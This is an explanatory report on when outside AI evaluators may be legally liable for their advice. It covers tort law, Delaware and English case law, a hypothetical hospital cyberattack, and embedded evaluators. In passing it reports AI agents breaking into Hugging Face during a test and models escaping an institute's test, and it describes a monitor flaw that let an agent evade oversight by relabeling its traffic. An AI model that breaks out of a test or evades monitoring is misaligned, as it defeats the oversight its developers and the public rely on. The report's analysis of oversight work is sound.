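# When outside AI evaluators and auditors are legally liable for the advice they give developers

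## Who evaluates AI systems, and who might sue them

AI evaluators are people and organizations outside an AI developer that test its models or judge how it manages risk. A developer, meaning a company that builds and releases AI models, might ask one to test whether a new model can help with a cyberattack, compare the developer's safety practices with a written standard, or suggest better safeguards. If the model later injures someone, that person's lawyers will look at everyone involved in its release, which may include the evaluator. Whether the evaluator would then owe any money is an open legal question. There is little case law on AI, so most of the answer has to come by analogy from the many cases about accountants, product certifiers, engineers, architects and financial advisers whose work went wrong.

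The word "evaluator" covers several jobs. An auditor checks a developer against stated criteria and reports a conclusion for others to use. A certifier states that a product or process meets a standard. An adviser recommends, for a fee, what the developer should do and leaves the decision to the developer. One organization can do all three jobs for the same client in the same month, and much of the legal trouble starts with this overlap.

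### The evaluators and who pays them

The best-known specialists are METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which began as nonprofits. METR measures how far AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) can get on long projects. Apollo checks whether models deceive the people running them, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. These groups publish much of their work for free. After some 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published reports on what the agents had done, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Grants can cover salaries for such work, but only the developer can give evaluators access to an unreleased model.

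Accounting and security firms work on ordinary commercial terms. Accountants sell SOC 2 reports, which assess a company's internal controls in areas such as security and privacy. The company then shows the report to its customers. Security firms attack a system with the owner's permission and list which attacks worked. The client pays for both kinds of work, but often someone else wants the results most.

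Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are publicly funded. They also test AI systems together. In 2025, Singapore and the UK led a joint exercise on AI agents, for which Kenyan researchers built tasks and translated test data but have no documented role in running the models. A claimant who sued a government institute would first have to overcome the rules that protect governments from lawsuits, which don't cover private evaluators.

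Payment matters to liability because it can affect whether an evaluator is free to speak. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define an evaluation as independent when evaluators can use their own judgment and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises, and found that evaluators who designed a test but did not control the resources it ran on were at most partly independent. A developer that supplies access can also withdraw it, so the same mechanism applies to paid engagements with large American developers, although none of the projects studied resembles one.

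In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new state laws on evaluators, summed up what evaluators tell her about developers: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compared letting developers choose their evaluators to bond ratings before 2008, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool that hires the evaluators, an idea the developer Anthropic has also endorsed.

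Testing gradually turns into design advice because a tester who has spent two weeks getting past a model's safeguards knows exactly which ones failed, and the developer may have nobody better to ask about a fix. The developer patches the model and requests a retest. The tester explains why the patch doesn't work, and after another round or two has helped design the safeguard it came to examine. Some policy people favor this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that assessments done only to satisfy a law make it harder for assessors to win support for "deeper changes in companies". But if the product does harm, an evaluator that changed it will find it harder to argue that it was only an observer, and some audit laws restrict combining testing with design advice.

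### The White House accord

More of these engagements are coming soon. On September 29, 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company undertook to have four layers of control over its most advanced models:

- internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended
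- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent board committee that oversees the reports and sees that problems get fixed

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. As The National Law Review pointed out, it also sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence and no testing method, and it does not require anyone to publish the results.

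*AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that followed on December 3. By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold the board committee's meeting by the same day. None of these dates is a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

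Under the accord, the outsider assesses whether controls are working, which sounds like a periodic check. The White House's December statement, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), has companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An evaluator that signed a contract with that wording would have promised broader and more continuous work, and an injured person's lawyer would quote it.

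### The basic law

An evaluator can owe obligations under contract or tort law. A contract binds the parties who made it, and usually only they can sue on it. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim money from the wrongdoer, even if the two never dealt with each other. In the United States, tort law comes mainly from state courts, so each state has its own version. These versions are closely related but can lead to different results on the same facts.

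Negligence is the most important tort here, and a claimant must prove four things to win. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming a particular person or group. The claimant must also prove breach, which is a failure to take that care, and causation, which means that the breach in fact caused the harm and that the link between them is close enough for the law. Finally, the claimant must prove damage of a kind that courts compensate.

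A developer's duty of care is fairly easy to identify. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) starts from the general rule that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, and owes this duty to anyone their activity foreseeably puts at risk. A contract can sometimes limit the duty but does not create it. The paper concludes that developers already face considerable exposure to liability. An evaluator's position is less clear, because the developer created the danger and the evaluator only examined it or gave an opinion about it.

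Causation is harder to prove when a crime comes between the careless act and the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that, under the modern approach, a third party's misuse breaks the chain of causation if the defendant could not have foreseen it. An evaluator hired to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks would struggle to argue that a cyberattack was unforeseeable. But foreseeability is a flexible concept, and some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for misuse that anyone could have predicted, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society.

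Courts sometimes impose strict liability, which makes a defendant pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. They do this for storing explosives in a populated area and, in many states, for selling some defective products. In Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says courts are unlikely to apply strict liability to AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. The case for applying it to evaluators looks even weaker, because they don't sell or release models, so claimants will probably have to prove carelessness.

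The kind of loss also matters. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a ventilator and a patient suffers brain damage. Courts will readily hear a negligence claim for the physical injury, including the resulting medical bills and lost wages. If the developer's share price falls on the news, its shareholders suffer a purely financial loss, meaning one that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or property. Courts are much more reluctant to compensate this kind of loss in negligence, because one mistake can cost an unlimited number of strangers money. They usually require something extra, such as a close relationship or a statement made for that claimant's use.

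The last distinction is between direct and secondary liability. An evaluator is directly liable if its own careless work caused the harm, and secondarily liable if someone else committed the wrong and the evaluator is answerable for its part in it. The main form of secondary liability is aiding and abetting, which means knowingly giving substantial help to someone else's wrong. Carelessness alone is not enough for that claim, so it depends heavily on what the evaluator knew.

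### The possible claimants

| Claimant | Typical loss | Likely claim against the evaluator | What the claimant has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Wasted fees, repair costs, compensation it paid to victims | Breach of contract or professional negligence | What the evaluator promised, that the work fell short, and that the loss followed; it must also get past any cap in the contract |
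| Injured users and bystanders | Injury, death or damaged property | Negligence | That the evaluator owed care to people it never dealt with, and then breach, causation and damage |
| Investors and customers | Money | Negligent misstatement or fraud | A false or misleading statement, reliance on it by someone entitled to rely, and a resulting loss; fraud also requires knowledge or recklessness |
| Public authorities | Harm to the public | Consumer protection law or public nuisance | A breach of the particular law, often without having to show that any one person relied on a statement |

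The developer has the clearest legal connection to the evaluator, but it may have given up some of its rights to sue when it negotiated their contract. Bystanders may suffer the worst injuries and have not agreed to limit their rights, but they must persuade a court that a testing firm they had never heard of owed them a duty of care.

### The lawsuits so far

A search of news coverage on December 6, 2026 found no lawsuit against anyone for testing or auditing an AI model, though one may have been filed without being reported. The many AI lawsuits in the news are against companies that build or sell AI.

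The largest group of suits concerns ChatGPT. In February 2026 a judge ordered that a set of California suits against OpenAI be coordinated as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court, 2026). By July there were about two dozen claims that the chatbot had led people to suicide or other harm, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In Lyons v. OpenAI, a federal case over a mother-and-son murder-suicide, the judge has refused to dismiss at least part of the claim, according to Hagens Berman, the law firm that brought the case.

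Public authorities and campaign groups have also sued developers. The Florida Attorney General sued several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. A nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. In November 2026, four more nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to block development of their models, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Paying subscribers have brought an antitrust claim over an alleged agreement to slow down, and The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) lists only developers as defendants. In the best-known hiring case, Mobley v. Workday, the defendant is the company that sells the screening tool.

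Investors are also suing more often. Cornerstone Research, which tracks securities litigation, counted seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026, according to The Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026). Investors usually allege that a company exaggerated its AI or hid what it cost. An evaluator's favorable summary, repeated to investors, could one day feature in such a case.

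Two suits come closer to involving evaluators. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. The estate says that Microsoft reviewed the model, GPT-4o, and signed off on it before release (Axios, *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case*, 2025), "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and, according to the estate, profited directly from the model, so its position is very different from that of a testing firm paid a fixed fee. But the estate's theory would also fit an evaluator that approved a release knowing that testing had been cut short. Carrier Management (2025) noted that in GPT-4o's system card, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI thanks Microsoft's teams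 for their "partnership on safe deployment". Developers also thank outside testers in these documents. News coverage has not yet reported a ruling on Microsoft's liability.

The other case is about a certification. In March 2026 attackers slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program, and the tainted versions were live for about 40 minutes. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, was among the victims, and hackers claimed to have taken about four terabytes of its data. In White and Beltran v. Mercor, filed in federal court in Texas, the plaintiffs sued Mercor, LiteLLM's maker and Delve, the compliance company through which LiteLLM had obtained its security certifications. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, they allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports from templates, with the auditor's conclusions written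 before the customer had supplied any evidence. Nobody has proved this, and Delve disputes parts of similar allegations by a whistleblower, according to Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*.

Delve certified security controls and did not test models, and the plaintiffs accuse it of inventing evidence, which is far worse than missing something in an honest test. But the plaintiffs' data sat with Mercor, which was not a Delve customer but used software made by one, LiteLLM. If a court accepts that a certifier can be liable to people this far removed from it, claims against AI evaluators by injured people who never dealt with them will look more plausible.

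Evaluators will probably appear in later suits. If Calo is right that claimants must prove negligence, they will have to show what was wrong with a developer's testing, release decisions, monitoring or safeguards. To do that, they will ask for the test reports, which name the evaluators.

### The hospital case

This report applies each legal question to the same hypothetical case. A developer pays an evaluator $450,000 to test a new model for three weeks and advise on the design of its safeguards. The model has a rule to refuse almost any request related to hacking, including requests from professional network defenders. The evaluator recommends replacing this rule with a filter that blocks only certain kinds of request. It also publishes a summary saying that it found no evidence that the model gives reliable help with cyberattacks. The developer adopts the advice and releases the model.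 Later, an attacker uses the model in a cyberattack on a hospital.

The attack causes $25 million in economic loss, such as repairs, lost income and medical bills, and $15 million in noneconomic loss, such as patients' pain and families' grief. The total of $40 million is nearly 89 times the evaluator's fee.

Economic loss includes more than purely financial loss. An injured patient's medical bills are economic, but they result from a bodily injury, so the patient can claim them along with damages for pain. It is less clear whether the hospital's lost income is purely financial, because if the attacker only locked its files, lawyers can argue over whether any property was damaged.

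Neither the hospital nor its patients had any dealings with the evaluator. The developer paid the evaluator for advice and received it. The facts so far do not include what the evaluator's own test logs showed about the narrower filter, or whether the evaluator could have delayed the release.

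## Deciding whether the evaluator was an adviser or a gatekeeper

The hospital's lawyers would call the evaluator a gatekeeper. It tested the model before release and published a reassuring summary, and they would say the developer could not have released the model without the evaluator. The evaluator's lawyers would call it an adviser, because the developer was free to ignore its recommendation. The two roles differ in law: an adviser helps a client with the client's own decision, while a gatekeeper gives or refuses approval mainly for other people's benefit. But in the leading cases the label on its own did not decide who paid. Courts looked at what the outsider had agreed to do, for whom, and which danger the work was meant to guard against. An evaluator can be an adviser for part of a job and close to a gatekeeper for the rest.

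### What makes someone a gatekeeper

The idea of a gatekeeper comes from American writing on financial markets. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, traces it to the law professor Reinier Kraakman, who in the 1980s described private parties that can disrupt a client's misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, a company that wants to sell shares to the public needs an auditor to sign off on its accounts. If the accounts are false and the auditor refuses, the sale stalls even if no regulator has discovered the fraud.

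John Coffee, another law professor, explained that an auditor with many clients needs all of them, and their investors, to believe it is honest. Helping one dishonest client earns it one fee but risks the rest of its business, so it normally makes more money by refusing.

Langenbucher also explains when this calculation goes wrong. One client's fees can grow so large that they outweigh the value of the auditor's reputation. A firm that hopes to sell consulting work to the same managers has another reason to seem accommodating. Investors often cannot tell afterwards that a gatekeeper failed, and the value of a good reputation can fluctuate widely during a market boom.

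Several of these problems look worse for AI evaluators. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so an evaluator that specializes in the most advanced models has few possible clients, and losing any of them would badly hurt its business. A poor test may also never be discovered, because it is hard to count the attacks that a better safeguard would have stopped. Scholars disagree about whether strict liability for gatekeepers should make up for weak reputations, and Langenbucher thinks the version proposed for financial markets would not suit AI.

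Scholars also disagree on who counts as a gatekeeper. Auditors are the standard example, but writers have used the word for investment banks, securities lawyers, credit rating agencies and independent directors. Langenbucher applies it to three groups in AI: established audit firms, new specialist firms, and bodies that a government runs or accredits. Many organizations in those groups can't stop a developer from releasing a model. If the developer commissions an audit by choice and can release its model without one, it doesn't need the auditor's cooperation.

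### The accountant as public watchdog

The U.S. Supreme Court's best-known description of an auditor's public role comes from United States v. Arthur Young & Co. (1984), a dispute over whether the Internal Revenue Service could see an auditor's working papers. Arthur Young audited the oil company Amerada Hess. During a routine tax audit of the company, the IRS found $7,830 of questionable payments from a "special disbursement account" and opened a criminal investigation. It then demanded the papers in which Arthur Young had estimated how much extra tax Amerada might owe. These papers showed where the company's tax return was weakest, and Amerada told the firm not to hand them over.

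An appeals court protected the papers, comparing them to a lawyer's preparatory work, which is protected. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the analogy. A lawyer is a client's "confidential adviser and advocate" and must present the client's case as favorably as possible. An auditor who certifies a company's public accounts owes its ultimate allegiance to the creditors, shareholders and investors who read them. The court called this a "public watchdog" function and said it required total independence from the client.

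The court also described the auditor's leverage. If managers withheld information about their tax reserves, the auditor would have to issue a qualified or adverse opinion on the accounts, or decline to give one, and responsible managers would not risk that.

An AI evaluator's test logs resemble those working papers, so evaluators that expect to keep their logs private have reason to worry. But the case was about the IRS's unusually broad power to demand documents, and the court did not decide whether investors could sue a careless auditor for money. Federal rules also required public companies to file audited accounts, which gave the auditor its public role. An evaluator working under the voluntary White House accord can argue that no law has made it a watchdog, though that argument would sound weaker if the evaluator had called itself one in its publicity.

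### The bank that Delaware would not call a gatekeeper

Delaware's courts have dealt more directly with outsiders who advise on a decision and leave it to the client. Rural/Metro, an ambulance company, hired the investment bank RBC in late 2010 to advise a committee of its board on the company's options, which came to include a sale. Around the same time, rumors spread that EMS, the owner of Rural/Metro's main competitor, was for sale. RBC realized that private equity firms bidding for EMS might also be interested in Rural/Metro, and that if it was running the Rural/Metro sale, those firms would have a reason to hire it to help finance their bids for EMS. The financing work promised much larger fees.

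RBC did not tell the board about this plan. It ran the Rural/Metro sale alongside the EMS auction, which kept some potential bidders away. Near the end, while leading the price negotiations, it lobbied the winning bidder, Warburg Pincus, for a role in financing the purchase. On the day the directors approved the deal, RBC gave them a valuation without telling them how it had changed the analysis.

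Warburg paid $17.25 a share, and the trial judge found that the shares had been worth $21.42. Across all the shareholders in the case, the difference came to about $91.3 million. The directors settled for $6.6 million, and a second bank, Moelis, settled for $5 million. RBC went to trial alone, and the judge ordered it to pay 83% of the loss, or $75.8 million.

Directors owe their company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty and care that the law imposes on those who manage other people's property. RBC was not a director, so the shareholders accused it of aiding and abetting the directors' breach. They had to prove that a fiduciary relationship existed, that the directors breached their duty, that RBC knowingly participated in the breach, and that it caused the loss.

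In *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the award. A securities industry group had objected that an adviser would now be liable for its client's accidental mistake. The court answered that RBC had intentionally duped the directors into the mistake. It also rejected RBC's argument that Moelis's separate valuation had broken the chain of causation, partly because Moelis's fee, like RBC's, depended on a deal. A developer that hires a second evaluator on the same terms as the first should not expect the second opinion to cure a conflict of interest.

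The trial judge, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, had gone further than the case required. He reasoned that directors often lack the expertise to value a company or design a sale, and that financial advisers "function as gatekeepers" when they supply it. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to adopt this description in footnote 191. It wrote that an adviser's role is "primarily contractual in nature" and that sophisticated parties negotiate what the adviser will do. The court wanted to keep its ruling narrow, and calling advisers gatekeepers might suggest that they were liable whenever they failed to stop directors from being careless.

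DeMott (2016) points out in *Fiduciary Breach, Once Removed* that, for tort law, the word "gatekeeper" does not settle what conduct a gatekeeper's duty requires, who benefits from the duty, or who can sue over a breach. Everyone has a duty not to commit deliberate wrongs such as fraud, but that does not give an adviser a further duty to stop its client from doing wrong. An adviser can take on that further duty voluntarily, or a regulation can impose it.

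Still, the footnote did not make the contract a complete defense. RBC's engagement letter allowed it to explore financing for a buyer, but the wording was general and revealed none of the conflicts that later emerged. The court said a banker must not undermine the advice it knows the directors will rely on. DeMott reads this as a reminder that knowingly deceiving a client is a deliberate wrong, even if the contract describes the job narrowly.

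Suppose an AI evaluator recommends a narrower filter to a developer's board and hides that it is negotiating to sell the developer that filter. If the directors approve the change without proper information and the company's value collapses after an attack, shareholders could base a claim on the RBC case. An evaluator that gave bad advice but had no hidden interest would be much safer. The injured hospital patients could not use this claim in either situation, because the directors owe their fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders.

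### Active help and silence

Two later rulings, both about buyers of companies, made this kind of claim harder to win. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains them in *Delaware Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Aiding-and-Abetting Claims Against Financial Advisor* (2026). In Mindbody (2024), the buyer had been able to review the proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before they vote on a deal. The buyer had promised in the contract to help correct it but let misleading passages stand. The trial court held the buyer liable, and the Delaware Supreme Court reversed. To be liable, a helper must actually know that the other person is breaching a duty and that its own conduct is wrongful. It must also give substantial help, which means "active participation rather than passive awareness".

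Columbia Pipeline (2025) reversed a second judgment against a buyer on similar grounds. The court added that having had reason to know of the breach is not enough to make a buyer liable. In the RBC case, it had described the test as actual or constructive knowledge, the latter meaning what a person should have known. Under both recent rulings, judges weigh how serious and clear the underlying wrong was, how much help the defendant gave, how close the parties were, and what the defendant knew.

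Claims against advisers have survived because advisers work for the company, whereas buyers negotiate against it. In Electric Last Mile (January 2026), the investment bank Jefferies had advised a shell company on buying an electric-vehicle business, for a fee of $19.3 million that depended on the deal closing. Shareholders say that Jefferies had figures from an earlier job that contradicted the projections. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick refused to dismiss the claim, even though the client had agreed in the engagement letter not to rely on the accuracy of the information behind the bank's analyses. She accepted that merely reviewing a misleading proxy statement would not be enough to support the claim, but Jefferies had also written presentations for the board and the shareholders that contained some of the same alleged errors.

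Cleary Gottlieb criticizes the ruling because the judge treated everyone at Jefferies as knowing the same things, without asking whether separate teams had handled the two jobs. That treatment may change at trial, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's allegations are true.

A month later, the question came before Laster, the judge whose gatekeeper remark the Delaware Supreme Court had disowned, in EngageSmart, a shareholder suit over the sale of a software company. *Aiding & Abetting* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Laster dismissed the claim against the buyer but let claims against the company's financial adviser, Goldman, go forward. The shareholders allege that Goldman helped the controlling shareholder structure the deal, tipped off the buyer about an acceptable price, and shut out the adviser to the directors' special committee.

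They also say that Goldman hid its business relationships, which made the proxy statement misleading. Laster found that the claim fits the RBC case exactly if it "remains good law". But under the newer rulings, an adviser who withholds information is only passive, even if it had a known duty to provide that information, unless it owed a duty directly to the shareholders. Laster wrote that the RBC opinion supports such a duty "in passing and only in three words". He put off the issue until trial, so it is still unclear how much of the RBC ruling on disclosure survives.

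An evaluator therefore takes on more risk by writing a document than by reviewing one. If it reviews a developer's draft safety document and fails to mention an error, its position is like that of the buyer in Mindbody. In the hospital case, the evaluator wrote the public summary itself, so it could not say that its part in that statement was passive. The claimant would still have to show what the evaluator knew.

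### The English approach

English law used to distinguish formally between "advice" and "information". A professional who advised a client on whether to enter a transaction could be responsible for all its foreseeable consequences, while one who only supplied information was responsible for the consequences of that information being wrong. Litigants argued at length over which category a particular accountant or valuer belonged in, and they would have had the same argument about an AI evaluator that both tests and recommends.

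The UK Supreme Court changed the question in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021). The society was a small mutual lender that offered lifetime mortgages, and Grant Thornton was its auditor. The society had bought long-term interest rate swaps, contracts meant to protect it against changes in the cost of borrowing. From 2006, Grant Thornton told it every year that it could use hedge accounting, which kept swings in the swaps' value out of its reported capital.

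Grant Thornton's advice was wrong and negligent. When the mistake came to light in 2013, the society had to restate its accounts and no longer had enough capital to satisfy its regulator. It got out of the swaps early, at a cost of more than £32 million. Two lower courts held that this loss fell outside the auditor's responsibility, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

Under its method, a court first identifies the risk that the professional's duty was meant to guard against, judged objectively from the client's reason for seeking the advice. The court then asks whether the loss came from that risk. The society had wanted to know whether hedge accounting would let it run its business within the capital rules. The swaps became ruinous because it could not use hedge accounting, so its loss fell within the duty.

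Judges may ask whether the client would still have lost the money if the advice had been correct, but only as a cross-check on their answer. The court said that judges should not treat the old labels as a rigid rule. It also halved the damages because the society had made its position worse by matching mortgages and swaps too ambitiously. Lord Leggatt agreed with the result but preferred to ask whether what made the advice wrong had also caused the loss. Lord Burrows put more weight on dividing the risk fairly between the parties.

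Grant Thornton's dispute was with its own client, so the case gives the hospital no direct claim. The case would matter if the developer compensated the hospital and then sued the evaluator in England to recover the money. The developer wanted a filter that allowed legitimate security work and still stopped attackers. If an attacker got usable help because the filter was too narrow, the harm would be the kind the advice was about. If the model instead gave a patient the wrong dose of a drug, the loss would probably fall outside the evaluator's duty, even if the developer would have delayed the release without the evaluator's help.

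The cross-check would matter in closer cases. Suppose the attacker entered the hospital's network with a stolen password and used the model only to translate a ransom note. The attack would have happened even if the filter had worked as the evaluator said, so the evaluator would have a good defense.

### A working test

No court has yet adopted a test for AI evaluators, but a lawyer can mostly determine whether one was an adviser or a gatekeeper by asking five questions drawn from these cases: who may rely on the report, whether the evaluator's refusal would stop the release, who chose the scope, whether the evaluator recommended the design it later judged, and how it was paid. The lawyer should ask them about each piece of work separately, because one engagement may include both a private memo and a public report.

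Reliance matters most for people who have no relationship with the evaluator. In the hospital case, the evaluator gave its design advice only to the developer, which points to an adviser. But it published the summary, so anyone deciding whether to trust the model could read it. With respect to the summary, the evaluator looks more like the accountant in Arthur Young, although whether any particular reader may sue is a separate question.

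The scope of the summary also matters. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that a finding should apply only within a stated boundary, which includes the version tested, the permitted uses and anything left out. They would require a new review when the developer updates the model. If the hospital evaluator ran its tests under the old refusal rule, its summary would describe a safer product than the one the developer released, and a careful evaluator would have recorded which rule was in place during testing.

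An evaluator becomes a gatekeeper when its refusal can stop a release. That power can come from a statute, a clause in the developer's contract with a customer, or a market in which nobody buys an untested model. US meat inspection shows the power in its strongest form. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that a plant may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present. An AI evaluator that can only object to a release has far less power. The developer's emails would be good evidence, since they may show whether anyone thought the release depended on the evaluator's approval. But the ability to stop a release does not by itself create a duty to the people the release may hurt.

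Developers usually choose the scope of an outside evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues observe that these evaluations happen when a developer invites or pays for them, so the developer controls the terms. Delaware law allows a client to limit an adviser's work. In Houseman v. Sagerman (2014), which DeMott also discusses, a board hired a bank for limited services and decided not to pay for a formal opinion on whether the price was fair. The court would not infer from the limited work that the bank knew of a breach by the directors. An evaluator that tests only what its client asks for can similarly argue that its role was limited, but this is harder to argue against a reader of a public summary that does not mention the limits.

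The evaluator's part in the design can't be separated from its later opinion. Grant Thornton advised its client that an accounting method was acceptable and then approved accounts that used it. The hospital evaluator proposed the narrow filter and then published a conclusion about the model's safety, so it had a reason to find that its own proposal worked.

Payment is useful evidence of the evaluator's role but seldom decides it alone, since clients pay both gatekeepers and advisers. A fee that depends on release is the worst arrangement. In the RBC case, the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that fees tied to a sale can give banks an incentive to get a good price, but warned that they can also distort advice about whether to sell at all. A release bonus would create the same problem for an evaluator whose tests showed that the developer should wait. If the hospital evaluator's fee was most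 of its income for the year, a claimant would argue that it could not risk upsetting its client.

On these facts, the hospital evaluator was an adviser when it proposed the filter and acted more like an auditor when it published the summary. It was a gatekeeper only if the developer could not launch without the summary. A claimant would therefore do better to sue over the statements in the summary than to try to prove that the evaluator controlled the launch.

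### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Embedded evaluators are harder to classify. They work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with employee-like access to internal systems and staff. In an early example, METR's David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents (METR, 2026). He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which have since been fixed.

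One flaw, according to Charnock and colleagues, was that Anthropic's monitoring covered only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, its programming tool. An agent could relabel its traffic by changing a single setting and so avoid the monitor altogether. An evaluator that describes a flaw this precisely comes close to recommending how to fix it.

Charnock and colleagues recommend making these assessments continuous, partly so that evaluators can test whether repairs last. That makes good engineering sense, but an evaluator may then recommend a change in March and judge it in June. To protect independence, they also suggest rotating staff and having colleagues outside the developer review the findings. This review would help only if those colleagues were willing to criticize their own organization's advice.

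The reported terms differ a good deal in what outsiders may publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes METR's second and much larger arrangement with Anthropic, announced in October 2026, which gives six METR employees company hardware and office space. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI that summer. In November, Apollo agreed to send a team of six into OpenAI for four months, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

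| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator may publish | What the developer controls | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Its own assessments, without prior approval | Redactions in set categories, such as customer data; METR may explain them publicly | CNA, UA.News |
| SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, for Anthropic (lowest tier, not embedded) | Results of narrow reviews, with permission | Whether the results come out at all | UA.News |
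| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | A broad summary of a 61-page private report | Redactions, which the evaluators could not disclose on their own | CNA |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Two reports on methods, conclusions and limits | Redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavorable; information from staff conversations also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Mowshowitz |

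METR's October arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the public watchdog in Arthur Young, because METR can address the public directly and Anthropic cannot block an unfavorable report. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of placing permanent examiners inside large banks, but those examiners represent a government with legal powers over the bank. METR's reported terms allow it to publish its findings but not to stop a release. A public report may put pressure on a developer, but only if someone outside the company is willing to act on it.

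In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood were closer to advisers than gatekeepers. OpenAI received detailed findings, of which the public saw only an outline. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. If a patch fails, the two groups can reasonably say that they identified the flaw but never certified the patch.

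The evaluators also differ in how they are funded. METR runs on donations, although developers have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Accenture, a consulting firm, has much closer ties to a developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against mixing embedded work with other significant business. A claimant would cite Accenture's commercial ties as RBC's opponents cited the bank's hopes of winning financing work. An important difference is that Accenture's ties are public, while RBC hid its plans from its client.

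People disagree about whether embedding makes evaluation more independent. Charnock and colleagues favor it because it lets outsiders see systems that remote tests can't reach. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluation on developers' terms will come to seem normal, and that evaluators will neglect the businesses and members of the public who use the models. In a liability case, an embedded evaluator will find it harder to deny knowing about a danger because it learns more about the systems. A court may also see it as part of the developer's own safety effort because it works so closely with the developer's staff.

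A careful agreement can separate the roles, for example by naming who may rely on each report and requiring a different team to test any fix that the evaluator suggested. Charnock and colleagues also propose a safe harbor, in which the developer promises not to sue the evaluator for good-faith work within the agreed scope. That would protect the evaluator from lawsuits by its client, but not from lawsuits by the hospital or its patients, who would not have signed the agreement.

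## Harm done by the test itself

An evaluator can also harm someone directly, if a model it is testing gets out of the test environment and attacks a stranger's computers. The evaluator then can't argue that it only gave advice and left the decision to the developer, because it was running the model. Several tests went wrong this way in 2026, one of them at a government evaluator.

### The UK institute's test

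In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave the models internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. Both choices were common practice among evaluators who wanted to measure the most a model could do.

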